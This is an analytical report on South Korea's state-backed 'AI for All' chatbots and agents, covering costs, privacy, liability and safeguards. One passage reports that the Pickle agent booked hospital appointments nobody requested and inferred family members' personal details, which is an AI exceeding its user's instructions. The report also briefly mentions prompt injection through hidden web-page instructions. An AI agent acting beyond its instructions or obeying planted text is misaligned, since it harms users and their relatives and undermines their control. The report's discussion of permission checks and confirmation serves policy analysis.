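South Korea has two common resident-registration documents, the *deungbon*, which covers a whole household, and the *chobon*, which covers one person. Many callers will say only that the bank wants "the registration paper", so the AI needs to ask which one, as a clerk would. If it requested the wrong document, Government24 would still issue it, and the caller wouldn't discover the error until she reached the bank.

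The identity check is hard to reconcile with the promise that people won't need an app. Telecompaper's *SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus launch campaign to promote QR-based ID check* describes PASS as a mobile authentication platform, and people normally use it through an app. SK Telecom could send a code by text message instead, which would suit an older phone better. Even then, a carrier can confirm only the identity of the person the line is registered to, so a woman whose phone is registered in her daughter's name might fail the check. The telephone service should be most useful to people who have older phones or rely on relatives for their phone line.

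The interior ministry has been trying to end the PASS app's display of identity cards, citing forgery, but the carriers object that the bigger problem is how people check the cards on the spot, according to 박 (2026), in *PASS 신분증 폐지 기류에 통신 3사 반발…QR 검증 강화 제안*. Forgers can imitate a card on a screen well enough to fool a shopkeeper. The dispute wouldn't by itself block certificates, because confirming a caller's identity is a different function.

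The link to Government24 is probably the most important step, because SK Telecom can't build it alone. Kim Ji-hoon said that good API connections on the government's side mattered more than how much information the company held, and that discussions were continuing. In late November the science ministry was still consulting other ministries about connections to public data. Without the link, A.All could tell the woman which document she needs and how to get it, but couldn't get it for her.

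Every step in the sequence also has to work. *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"* (안, 2026) reports on a column by Yoo Kyung-sang, who runs SK Telecom's AI division, in which he says that small errors accumulate as an agent plans, searches, uses tools and acts. If each of those four steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and nearly one caller in five would not get the right certificate. At 99% per step, about 4% of tasks would fail. Yoo therefore wants the programme judged by completed tasks instead of conversations, which seems right, provided the operators count a wrong certificate as a failure.

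With KT's approach, the woman would get an explanation and a link, and would do the rest herself. The AI would have fewer chances to make mistakes, but she would already need to be comfortable using Government24, in which case she might not have needed the AI.

### Three accounts under one brand

Anyone who wants to use all three services will probably have to register separately for each. The ministry's Kim Kyung-man said in September that this was likely because the operators run their services on different platforms, 안 reported. KT will use Daum accounts, and Kakao presumably uses existing KakaoTalk accounts. Kim said the ministry was discussing a common brand with the operators, and perhaps a common marketplace or entry point. So far the ministry has announced only the brand.

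On 26 November, less than three weeks before the launch, SK Telecom had chosen its product name but KT and Kakao had not. The shared name is meant to make people aware of the government's AI policy, while the separate names preserve the differences between the companies' products.

Lee Jong-geun explained in July that the number of services depended on how many bidders seemed capable of doing the job well. After the ministry chose three operators, Kim wanted them to compete on quality but also to cooperate. Separate accounts suit this arrangement. They also suit the July terms, which made each company responsible for storing and managing its own users' information. With a common account, someone would have to run the shared login and decide what the competitors could share.

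There are good arguments for keeping the services separate. People who prefer to make a phone call are often not the ones who prefer to type into KakaoTalk, and a single product would probably serve one group badly. If one service breaks down, people can use another. The ministry can also replace a weak operator without closing the whole programme, and no single company holds everyone's conversations.

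The drawbacks of having three services fall mostly on users, who have to work out which one suits them and may lose their earlier conversations or settings if they switch. The shared name adds to the confusion because it suggests that all three do the same things. Someone who hears that AI for All can issue certificates may open TokTok Baksa or Ieum Cube, neither of which can. A serious mistake by one operator could also damage trust in the other two.

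Separate sign-ups look like a small problem, because most people will settle on one chatbot and register once. A larger problem seems to be that the chatbots offer different public services. Access to a certificate or a benefit shouldn't depend on which company's chatbot a person prefers, especially when the state is helping to pay for all of them. The ministry could deal with most of this by requiring every operator to support the same basic list of public services, with a common identity check when someone applies. The companies could still compete on everything else, and nobody's chat history would have to move between them.

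## Beta tests, agent errors and personal data

The operators began testing their services, mainly the chatbots, with invited users in October. The agents, which could do more damage, were still being developed, and the rules for them are unfinished.

### What the October beta tested

안 recorded that by the kickoff on 4 September, only KT still thought it might start its beta in late September, as promised in the July plan. All three operators opened the closed beta on 16 October, according to 유. The launch stayed in December, so the delay left less time to fix faults, with 60 days between the start of outside testing and the public launch.

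The ministry scheduled its own first review for the same day. 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*, described the review as a private check of each beta service and how its operator would run it. The table lists the dates from the kickoff alongside the beta plans in 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*, published two weeks before the trial.

| Operator | Start date given on 4 September | Planned content of the beta |
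|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | October, after the Chuseok holiday | Chatbot linked to search, with checks on answer quality and ease of use |
| KT | Late September to early October | AI inside partners' sites; KT did not specify which functions |
| Kakao | Mid-October | Basic chatbot |

유 reported that the operators would begin testing with staff from their partner companies and from public institutions, and would look at user experience and stability. The ministry's Kim Kyung-man had said in September that the closed beta would centre on safety tests, because the government was cautious about safety and personal data. Neither he nor the operators explained what those tests would involve.

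The ministry and the operators do not appear to have published any results from the closed beta, including the faults testers found, or to have disclosed the number of testers or the standard a service had to meet before launch. Companies normally keep closed betas private, but this one tested a service that the state is paying for and recommending to everyone.

Insiders can find obvious faults quickly, but they are less useful for showing how a 74-year-old who has never used a chatbot will phrase a request, or what she will do when the answer makes no sense. A small trial is also likely to miss rare errors. If a fault affected one request in 10,000, testers who made 1,000 requests between them would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while a service that handled a million requests a day would produce it about 100 times.

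The beta's main limitation is that it started with few agent functions. Two days before it opened, SK Telecom was still developing its telephone agent and other functions for carrying out tasks, and was still studying problems with identity checks, security and payments. Unless the company thoroughly tested the few agent functions planned for the launch in November, members of the public will be the first large group to use them.

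Yoon Hyun-sang, who plans SK Telecom's A. assistant, said in October that global technology companies were moving so fast that his company preferred to release products quickly and improve them in response to customers. That is a sensible way to develop a chatbot, since people can ignore a poor answer and the company can correct the next one, but a bad way to develop anything that spends money.

### How an agent's error differs from a chatbot's

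When a chatbot makes a mistake, nothing happens until a person acts on it. She might notice that the income limit looks wrong, or the official form might reject her entry. An agent acts on its own mistakes without waiting for a person. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* describes a wrong application, cancellation or payment made under someone's identity as "an entirely different class of failure" from a wrong description of a benefit.

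These hypothetical cases show the difference:

| Request | Chatbot's error | Agent's error | What it takes to put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a childcare benefit | States the wrong income limit | Files a claim with the wrong income | Amending the claim and explaining a false statement made in her name |
| Change a train ticket | Gives the wrong departure time | Cancels a ticket she wanted to keep | Buying another, if any seats remain |
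| Pay a bill | Misstates the amount | Pays the wrong account | Getting the money back from a stranger |

Chatbot errors can also be serious. If a chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a pension, she may never apply, and nobody will discover the mistake. An agent that checked her records might have got it right. The argument for extra safeguards on agents is therefore that their actions tend to be harder to undo and more likely to happen without the person's knowledge.

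South Koreans saw some of these problems in the autumn with Pickle, an agent that a Korean team developed in Silicon Valley. It books trains and restaurants, orders goods and contacts customer-service centres, and it reached about 400,000 monthly active users within about 40 days of its Korean release (이, 2026, *'피클'이 촉발한 AI 비서 규율 논의…정부, 법 개정 만지작*). Users then reported that it had phoned hospitals to book appointments nobody had requested, and that it had inferred personal details about their families from the accounts they had connected (이, 2026, *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화"*). These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Pickle is not part of AI for All, and its users had chosen to try an experimental product. A government-backed service will attract people who are much less prepared for such mistakes.

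### The safeguards NIPA and the operators are preparing

NIPA's head, Park Yun-gyu, admitted on 26 November that planners had not initially given much weight to problems with agents. He expected the operators to introduce stronger measures on personal data and side effects. Moon Jang-won, who heads NIPA's AI utilisation division, said the three companies were sharing their work on privacy, security and guardrails (limits that stop an AI from doing certain things) and discussing how to manage the risks.

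Nineteen days before the launch, NIPA had described discussions but had not announced a common set of safeguards. Its clearest protective measure was to hold back the specialised agents until 2027, when they will also need extra budget, and to delay access for outside developers until the privacy and security arrangements are ready. Holding back the agents prevents errors such as buying the wrong ticket in the meantime.

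SK Telecom is considering asking users for consent again before the AI books or pays for anything, and requiring separate authentication for payments. Its telephone agent will call restaurants from the user's own number and tell the owner that it is an AI acting for that person. Kakao is preparing checks on outside agents, meant to stop them from accessing personal data without permission or harming users.

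Other organisations already use similar methods. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), spent about six weeks from July surveying 15 organisations in South Korea and abroad that develop or use AI. The organisations generally required a person's final approval for payments, changes to personal data, transfers of data outside the organisation and changes to an agent's permissions (최, 2026, *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야"*). Some also gave each agent only the access it needed, or ran it in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect other systems.

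In one design from the survey, a separate permission system decides whether the model may see or send personal data. If A.All worked this way, its model could request a caller's prescription history, but an ordinary program would check whether she had approved that use and refuse the request if she hadn't. The same check would apply even if someone had tricked the model with a hidden instruction on a web page. This design seems much better than relying on the model's judgement, although it can't prevent an agent from misusing information the user has allowed it to see.

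Asking users to confirm every action protects them less than it seems to, because people who approve ten harmless actions a day will soon approve the next one without reading it. Confirmation is even less effective by telephone, where an older caller has to remember the date, amount and recipient from a spoken summary. Asking only before payments, official applications and cancellations would probably work better.

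The companies that agents contact have imposed some of the most effective limits on them. Korail, the national railway, blocked Pickle and other automated programs from its ticketing system, according to *소비자는 편한데, 기업은 난색···'AI 에이전트'에 빗장거는 이유* (유, 2026). The three telephone carriers and Naver restricted agents that called their customer-service centres because the companies need to verify who is calling.

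These restrictions complicate the plans for AI for All. NIPA wants the service's agents to book Korail's KTX trains next year, and SK Telecom plans to have its AI phone other businesses, even though it restricts AI callers at its own. The restrictions need not block AI for All permanently. An agreed connection would let Korail identify the agent and the passenger, which it can't easily do when an outside program operates the ordinary booking page. But the service's operators will have to negotiate that access with each organisation.

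On 4 December the government said it would expand a consultative body for agent developers and platforms and look for ways to settle the unclear rules, according to 이데일리's *박채근 피클 대표 "플랫폼과 소통 창구 부족했다"…정부, 협의체 확대* (2026). Pickle's chief executive, Park Chae-geun, acknowledged at the time that his company had not communicated enough with the platforms.

### What the hacking contest tested

The science ministry also held an AI hacking contest, the ACDC, in Seoul on 1 and 2 December. Contestants attacked servers that the organisers had set up for the contest. It was not a security test of AI for All, although Bae used the event to promise that the services would be free.

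The contest drew 1,040 people in 260 teams, and 160 people in 40 teams reached the final. *해커 160명, AI로 공·방 실력 겨룬다…'독파모·보안 특파모' 투입* (박, 2026) describes the four tasks they had eight hours to complete. In one, each team wrote an agent to explore a server without seeing its source code, find a weakness and exploit it. In another, the agent had to repair vulnerable code while keeping the service running, and then withstand the organisers' attacks. The teams also attacked one another's servers in timed rounds and wrote programs to complete missions based on Tetris.

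The hacking contest final is still relevant because the teams used four Korean models, including some from the state foundation-model project that supplies AI for All. Lee Jeong-wook, a member of the winning team from the security company AhnLab, thought the models could be trusted if they improved a little more (박, 2026, *AI해킹대회 우승팀 "독파모, 조금 더 발전하면 충분히 신뢰"*). This is encouraging, but he was judging them as tools for security experts. A model can be good at finding security flaws in a server and still reveal a user's data in response to a cleverly worded prompt.

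At the awards ceremony, Bae said hacking incidents would continue in 2027 and might increase, and he blamed the difficult transition to agents (박, 2026, *배 부총리 "일반인도 해킹 시대...고도화 방어 대책 필요"*). A more useful test for AI for All would let outside specialists attack the three finished services, using fake accounts and records, and would publish the faults once the operators had fixed them. No such test appears to have been announced.

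### Who answers when an agent causes harm

In comments to TechRadar, Nik Kairinos, chief executive of RAIDS AI, asked who would be responsible if a public agent caused harm: the government that commissioned it, the company that built it, or both. His company sells AI testing and monitoring systems and would benefit from stricter oversight, but the question is a good one. He added that citizens would not have chosen their provider and that many would not know which one they were using.

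That last part doesn't fit AI for All well. People will choose among three separately named services, but they won't know which company's model handled their request. Kairinos also leaves out the user, who is most likely to bear the loss at present.

Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, pointed to the United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracts, which is a template for countries to follow. It treats AI as a tool and, as a basic principle, attributes the legal effects of an automated contract to the user. If an agent bought the wrong train ticket, the purchase would therefore count as the passenger's. Choi noted that the model law leaves consumer protection and fair trading to each country, so whether the passenger had a claim against the agent's provider would depend on national law.

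South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, doesn't clearly do so. It has been in force since January 2026 and lists public services among its high-impact uses, meaning those that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, but that category may not cover everything in AI for All. An AI that decides who receives a benefit is an obvious candidate, a chatbot that explains the benefit is a much weaker one, and an agent that fills in the form is somewhere in between. The ministry does not appear to have announced how it classifies the three services.

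Even a high-impact label would not settle who must compensate a victim, because the rules on managing risk are separate from the rules on compensation. Eom Yeol, a senior AI policy official at the science ministry, said on 25 November that agents needed a legal definition and that the ministry was considering an amendment to the Act. Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, doubted that this would be enough. She thought agents would be very hard to handle under any current law, and that even defining them was difficult.

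Consider a wrong benefit claim filed through A.All. Several parties could be at fault:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The service misheard the caller's income | SK Telecom |
| The model chose the wrong benefit | The model's developer, or SK Telecom if it gave the model poor instructions |
| A government system supplied an outdated address | The public body that keeps the record |
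| The caller gave the wrong income and confirmed it | The caller |

The caller can't tell these cases apart because SK Telecom holds the recordings and the log of what each model did, so she would usually lose if she had to prove who was at fault.

Park Tae-woong, who heads the presidential AI strategy committee's subcommittee on public-sector AI, wants the agent's provider and the payment company to bear primary responsibility when a transaction goes beyond the user's explicit instructions. He said no such arrangement existed (안, 2026, *"AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?⋯사업자가 1차 책임져야"*). In his view, a company should not escape responsibility merely because it told users they were dealing with an AI or because they pressed a confirmation button.

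Companies object that this could hold them responsible for other people's faults. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association argued that a service provider might have to answer for technical features of a model that it cannot change. The objection has some force in AI for All, because the 30% rule prevents an operator from using only its own models.

Making the operator liable first still looks like the best rule. The user knows which service she used, and the operator can recover the cost from a model developer under their contract. The state should be directly liable for errors in its own records and decisions. It also bears some moral responsibility for the programme's design, because it set the quota and the timetable, but a claim for damages on that basis would be hard to make.

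A law now in preparation would partly address these problems. On 30 November the head of a research group advising the broadcasting and communications regulator outlined a bill to protect users of AI services (서, 2026, *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*). Providers would have to keep an agent within its instructions, ask before important actions, record what it did and let the user stop it at once. If an agent acted without confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume the provider was at fault.

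The presumption would help the caller in the benefit example, but only if A.All filed the claim without asking her. It would also encourage operators to ask for confirmation of almost everything, because each "yes" would weaken a later claim against them. Park's warning about the confirm button applies to this proposal too.

Very little of this will be in place on 15 December:

| Measure | What it would add | Status in early December |
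|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the AI Basic Act | A legal definition of agents and rules for them | Science ministry is considering it |
| AI user protection law | Confirmation, action records, a stop function and presumed fault | Outline only |
| User-protection guide from the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body | Eight items to explain to users, including an agent's powers, how to stop it and how to seek redress | Draft under outside review, with publication unlikely this year |
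| Privacy regulator's guide on agents | Advice on how agents should handle personal data | Due by the end of 2026 |

Some people in industry want companies to try voluntary rules first, so that legislators can see what a law needs to cover. Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor in Seoul, disagreed. She expected ministries to spend years negotiating and said that even next year would be too late. For AI for All, the ministry could act before this debate is settled by writing terms on confirmation, records and compensation into its agreements with three companies that already depend on it for computing support.

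### What the services may learn about people

The planned features need much more personal information than a chatbot that answers isolated questions. This table combines the plans in 김's October report and preview with those in 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*.

| Operator | Information the features would use |
|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Calls and texts; CVs and job interests; records of check-ups, treatment and prescriptions; official certificates |
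| KT | Past conversations and searches; interests and daily habits; age, area of residence and stage of life |
| Kakao | Identity checks; official documents that the service obtains and submits; the progress of unfinished applications |

Much of this is still in development, but KT planned for its AI to remember earlier conversations once the service launched in December. In KT's demonstration, the AI reminded a self-employed delivery worker that his vehicle inspection was due, then helped him find a test centre and book a slot. To give him this useful reminder, KT would have to keep information about his work and vehicle for months.

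SK Telecom has been discussing connections to government records with the interior ministry and the health and welfare ministry. Its plan to issue 83 certificates suggests what records the service could handle. A household registration certificate also names the caller's relatives, who haven't agreed to share their details. A.All would have little reason to keep a copy if it only passed the document on, but if it read the document to complete another form, the family's details might end up in its conversation history.

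### Whether operators may earn money from prompts

The science ministry has said it expects the operators to develop their own sources of revenue, and gave the use of prompt data as an example, according to TechRadar. Prompt data are the questions and instructions people type or speak to the AI. The ministry's example could cover using prompts to improve an operator's models, to choose advertisements, or to sell other companies statistics about what people ask. A person might accept one of these uses and object to another.

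John Park, a founding member of technical staff at the agent start-up AGI, Inc., argued in the same article that information from benefit claims should stay separate from advertising, commercial profiling and model training. He also said that people should be able to use essential services without agreeing to any other use of their data. The second condition matters because consent means little when someone who needs a disability benefit must either accept the terms or give up the easiest way to claim it.

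The best argument against complete separation is that it would make it harder to improve Korean models with data from their users, which is one of the programme's aims. Prompts about real problems with public services would be valuable for training. Operators also need some income if free access is to outlast state support. But ordinary conversations could supply much of the training data, provided users have a genuine right to refuse. Benefit claims would add relatively little and expose people far more.

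But separation would be hard, because people won't keep their benefit questions in one place. A man may mention losing his job while asking for a recipe, and KT's memory could then connect this with his age, neighbourhood and searches for a cheaper flat. Removing his name wouldn't always help, because a few unusual facts can identify someone in a small town. The operators would therefore need to separate data by what it reveals as well as by where the person entered it, and keep it out of the commercial side when in doubt. Partners such as Musinsa and Zigbang should not receive it at all.

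The ministry, the operators and the privacy regulator do not appear to have publicly replied to Park directly. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, is working on the relevant questions and plans to use Kim Byoung-pil's survey of 15 organisations in its guide on agents. Six of the organisations were unsure for what purposes the rules let them use information that an AI generates or combines, and six were unsure how long they may keep conversation records and long-term memory. If the guide comes out at the end of December, that will be about two weeks after KT's memory function is due to open.

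The operators have made only general promises about privacy. On 28 September the chief executives of SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus promised that they and their boards would oversee privacy themselves, and that their companies would build it into AI services from the design stage, according to 박 (2026), in *통신 3사 CEO, 보안사고 예방 직접 챙긴다…"국민 신뢰 쌓을것"*. 안 (2026) reported in *"개인정보 보호, CEO가 직접 챙긴다"…개보위, 이통3사 실태점검 추진(종합)* that the commission plans to inspect the carriers and publish what has improved, and that stricter legal duties take effect in March 2027. These measures concern the carriers' handling of personal data in general. They leave unclear whether SK Telecom could later use a person's question to A.All about her disability benefit to help sell something, which the company could clarify in one sentence of its terms of use.

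## What the government pays for

Most public spending on AI for All goes to computing. The government is supplying the operators with processors this year and plans to pay for renting more in 2027. The operators cover the remaining costs.

### The processors for 2026

The ministry is giving the three operators free use of a total of 512 Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) that can do the huge number of simultaneous calculations a language model needs. In July, Nam described a split of 256 for each of two operators, while Kim and Han described 256 for the top-ranked of three and 128 for each of the others. Both add up to 512, so the ministry probably fixed the total before it knew how many operators it would choose. It does not appear to have said whether it kept to the three-way split or which operator received the larger share.

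These GPUs are officially for developing the services. State support for inference (running a finished model to answer people's requests) begins in 2027, so the operators will have to handle the first two weeks of public use with the 512 GPUs and whatever they add themselves.

Nam reports that each operator had to estimate its own users and queries and make a matching investment. None appears to have published the amount it invested, so the state's share of the total cost is unknown. 김 reported in August that KT's bid included a plan to reduce costs by using Korean AI chips from Rebellions and software from Lablup and VESSL AI that gets more work out of each GPU.

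### The 250 billion won for 2027

The government's draft budget of 1 September proposed 250 billion won for AI for All in 2027. Three days later, the ministry's Kim Kyung-man explained how it would spend the money, in answers recorded by 안.

| Purpose | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rental | About 170 billion won | Based on the cost of renting some 2,000 B200s |
| Direct support | 30 billion won | 10 billion per operator, for running the systems, keeping them stable and working with partners |
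| Agents | 50 billion won | For expanding the range of agents, with the recipients undecided |

The rental budget works out at 85 million won per GPU a year, or about 9,700 won an hour if the GPU is available around the clock. This calculation assumes 2,000 GPUs, though the final number could change with rental prices. At the same price, a year's use of the 512 GPUs supplied in 2026 would be worth about 43.5 billion won.

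The 50 billion won for agents is the funding most likely to reach companies outside the three groups. But Kim said the ministry might also give this money directly to the operators' platforms. The operators would then receive 80 billion won in addition to the GPUs, and smaller developers would depend on them for a share.

AI for All accounts for less than 3% of the 9.42 trillion won that the ministry proposed to spend on AI in 2027. The ministry would spend much more, 3.85 trillion won, to secure 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin-class GPUs for developing advanced Korean models, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Some of those models may eventually run in AI for All, but the program's 250 billion won does not cover their development.

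The draft also doubled spending on AI safety technology to 15.2 billion won, as Henry Haggard of the Korea Economic Institute of America notes in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026). That is about half of what the operators would receive in direct support alone. The comparison leaves out the money the operators will spend on safety themselves, but it gives an idea of the government's priorities.

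### What the National Assembly passed

The National Assembly approved the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. Legislators cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's proposals and added 10.3 trillion, bringing the budget to 825 trillion won, according to 조's *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (2026).

The science ministry's total budget rose by 81.5 billion won to 29.73 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The ministry named AI for All among the projects it would speed up, but apparently gave no separate figure for it.

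Legislators probably kept all or most of the 250 billion won for AI for All. The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*. If legislators had removed the program entirely and changed nothing else, the budget would have fallen to about 9.2 trillion. Rounding would hide a cut of up to about 70 billion, so the exact amount remains unconfirmed.

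The programme faced questions about duplication. The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending for legislators, had listed it with two similar government projects: a platform for handling citizens' requests and the AI Citizen Secretary, which the interior ministry runs with Naver and Kakao. According to *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* (서, 2026), the office also thought AI for All's public-service agent closely resembled the work of a new science ministry task force that builds AI services in-house.

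In November the opposition tried to cut the task force's entire operating budget of 6.8 billion won. The task force had advertised 26 specialist posts and expected to fill only seven. Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition legislator, argued that the government was already working with private companies on such services and should concentrate on coordinating them. AI for All was thus part of the case for cutting a different project.

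The overlap still affects how well the 50 billion won is spent. The state could pay for several agents that fetch the same certificate, each with its own connection to government records, when one shared connection would be cheaper.

Ko Byoung-chul, a computer engineering professor at Keimyung University, wants the state to buy Korean AI services instead of building its own public chatbots. He worries that government chatbots would take business from private companies, and he thinks public contracts would give start-ups the sales record they need to find other customers. AI for All is somewhere between the two approaches. Private companies build and run the services, but the state subsidises their costs instead of buying a finished product at an agreed price. A start-up can benefit if an operator uses its model or agent, but otherwise it may have to compete with a free service.

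### How the ministry will divide the GPU money

Kim Kyung-man expects to know by about March 2027 which services people use most and how active their users are. He said the ministry will then probably divide the GPU budget by actual use, giving more to operators with more subscribers and more active users. The ministry has not announced a formula.

The rule makes practical sense because moving capacity from a service with idle GPUs to one with long queues helps more people. The rule also gives operators a reason to improve their services after winning the contract.

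If the three services had 8 million, 5 million and 2 million monthly users, and the ministry divided 2,000 GPUs in proportion to users, the operators would get about 1,067, 667 and 267. Each would have 7,500 users per GPU, so the largest service would not necessarily be faster. The equal payments of 10 billion won each would favour the smallest operator, which would receive 5,000 won per user, compared with 1,250 for the largest.

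What the ministry counts will matter more than the principle:

- **Subscribers or monthly users** would reward sign-up campaigns and notifications that bring people back briefly. Kakao would have an advantage because its service is inside an app that most of the country already uses.
- **Computing used** would reward long answers and wasteful software. An operator that found a way to answer the same questions with half the tokens could lose GPUs for it.
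- **Completed tasks** would come closest to what people want from an agent, but the ministry would need a common definition of a task and some way to check the operators' numbers.

Kim mentioned both subscribers and activity, which suggests a mix of the two measures. A mix would be harder to manipulate than a single number. But any simple measure of activity could hurt SK Telecom's telephone service, because an older woman who calls twice a month to ask about a benefit may gain a lot from the programme while adding little to measured activity.

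The timing also favours the operators that grow fastest at the start. A review at the beginning of March would cover only about 11 weeks of public use, including the first weeks, when many people will try the services out of curiosity. An operator might reasonably spend its money on publicity in January and postpone work on reliability until spring. The ministry could reduce this incentive by giving recent weeks more weight and by measuring whether people return.

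Ko has asked the government to publish its GPU distribution criteria early and to reserve some GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories. He was speaking about public GPUs in general, but early publication would also help the operators of AI for All, because they can't plan their own investment well without knowing what will earn them more support.

### What each user costs

Each of the three operators is aiming for 5 million monthly active users by the end of 2026. These targets add up to 15 million, but a person who uses more than one service is counted once for each, so the same 5 million people could in principle meet all three.

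The table divides the state-funded GPUs and the full 250 billion won by different numbers of users. It excludes anything the operators pay for themselves and is based on a fixed budget, regardless of how many people use the service.

| Monthly users | Users per GPU in 2026 | Users per GPU in 2027 | Public money per user in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million (complete overlap) | 9,800 | 2,500 | 50,000 won |
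| 15 million (targets added together) | 29,300 | 7,500 | 16,700 won |
| 23 million (current regular users of generative AI) | 44,900 | 11,500 | 10,900 won |
| 51 million (the whole population) | 99,600 | 25,500 | 4,900 won |

At 15 million users, the state would spend about 1,400 won per person a month. As more people join, both spending and available computing per user fall. Low spending per user could therefore mean that the programme is efficient or that it is overloaded.

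OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus in 2023 at 20 dollars a month. A year at that price would cost around 358,000 won, more than 20 times the public cost per AI for All user. The conversion uses the exchange rate implied by Haggard's budget figures, about 1,490 won to the dollar. The 250 billion won would pay for roughly 700,000 yearly subscriptions. Subscriptions for 15 million people would cost about 5.4 trillion won, more than half of the ministry's whole AI budget.

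The two prices cover different things. A subscription price helps pay for developing the model and may include a profit, while the 16,700 won excludes both the operators' investment and the state's spending on Korean models. Subscribers also tend to be heavier users, and a government could probably negotiate a discount for millions of people. Still, the gap is so large that the government could not realistically have bought everyone a standard subscription with this budget. A fairer test is whether AI for All is more useful than the free version of ChatGPT, which costs the Korean government nothing.

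### Whether 2,000 GPUs are enough

When the ministry presented its plan in July, an official at an AI company told Nam that it was unclear who would pay for tokens. Each question to a free service adds to that cost but brings in no revenue.

Nam estimated that 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs could serve about 18.4 million people a day. According to Nvidia's benchmark data, one B200 can produce about 10,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.3, an openly released model with 70 billion parameters. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, one GPU can answer about 200 people at once, and 256 can answer about 51,000. Nam assumed that each person asks four questions a day, that each answer takes 500 tokens, and that peak demand is six times the daily average.

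That apparently ample supply depends on efficient models and short, simple questions. A larger model would produce fewer tokens on the same hardware. Nam also noted that people new to AI might have longer conversations, and that unlimited free access could attract heavy users who now pay for foreign services.

The ministry responded with the September budget, when Gong Jin-ho said 2,000 B200s could handle about 10 million users a day and called the money sufficient. That is 5,000 daily users per GPU, a much more cautious estimate than Nam's of about 72,000. If Nam's figures for speed and peak demand are right, those 5,000 users could each receive nearly 29,000 tokens a day, or about 58 answers of 500 tokens. This leaves considerable room for larger models and longer conversations, although Gong does not appear to have explained his assumptions.

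This answer is fairly convincing for an ordinary chatbot in 2027. Even if the operators had 15 million monthly users, they would reach Gong's limit only if two-thirds of those people used the service on the same day.

Capacity looks tighter in December. At 5,000 daily users per GPU, the 512 GPUs available in 2026 could serve only 2.56 million people a day. If a third of 15 million monthly users opened a service on an average day, the operators would need about twice that capacity. They can add their own GPUs, and KT said in September that it was preparing its system for as many as 20 million users. But slow or failed answers are most likely in the first few weeks, when people will be forming an opinion of the services.

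### Why agents need more computing

A chatbot usually reads a question and writes one answer, while an agent repeatedly decides what to do, uses a tool and reads the result. At each step, the model normally has to take account of everything that has happened so far, so the text it processes keeps growing.

Suppose a man asks how to get from Seoul to Busan on Friday evening. A chatbot might read 1,000 tokens, including its standing instructions, and write an answer of 500. An agent that books the ticket might need eight steps: search for trains, compare fares, check his calendar, choose a seat, request his approval, pay, confirm the booking and send him the details. If it writes 300 tokens at each step and each tool returns 1,000, it will write 2,400 tokens, nearly five times as many as the chatbot. It will also read about 44,400, because it rereads the earlier steps at each new one. In total,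 the agent processes about 31 times as much text as the chatbot.

The true difference in cost would probably fall between those two figures. Reading a token takes less computing than writing one, and a well-designed system can store earlier work instead of repeating it. But a failed search or a rejected payment would add steps.

If one request in ten went to an agent like this, the service would need 1.4 to 4 times as much computing as for chat alone. If Gong's estimate of 10 million daily users covers only chat, the same GPUs could then serve about 2.5 million to 7.2 million people a day. According to 김's August report, the ministry accepts that token use will rise as agents improve, but no measurements from AI for All seem to be available. The operators' beta tests could have provided them if they had included more agent functions.

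This gives the ministry a financial reason, as well as a safety reason, to introduce agents gradually. The 50 billion won can help companies build agents, but every successful agent will then compete with ordinary chat for the GPUs that the other 170 billion won pays for.

### What "unlimited" can mean

Haggard describes the promise as "free and unmetered access" for every resident. With a fixed number of GPUs, "unmetered" can only mean that nobody has a personal quota. On Nam's assumptions about speed, 2,000 B200s could generate answers for about 400,000 people at once, or less than 3% of 15 million monthly users. Bigger models would reduce the number of people served at once.

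When demand exceeds capacity, an operator can make people wait, slow down everyone's answers or send more questions to a smaller model. None of these requires a quota, so the service could become slower or worse while remaining technically unlimited. A switch to a smaller model is the hardest to notice because the answer still arrives on time. Someone asking about a complicated benefit claim might prefer to wait a minute for the better model, but can't make that choice unless the operator tells them about the switch.

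A program that requested text continuously at 50 tokens a second would receive 4.32 million tokens a day, about as many as 2,160 people would receive if each asked Nam's four questions. A few thousand such programs could use as much capacity as several million ordinary users. Operators will almost certainly have to restrict automated use, and it would be sensible to say so before the launch.

The July terms promise unlimited use only for essential features, so an operator could let people ask as many ordinary questions as they like while limiting long research tasks or bookings. That would still be better than a free foreign chatbot that gives worse answers after a certain number of questions, especially for someone who needs several hours of help with a job application. But applying for public services should count as essential too, even though it may be one of the more expensive things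 the AI does.

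## Free or paid: how the services are meant to support themselves

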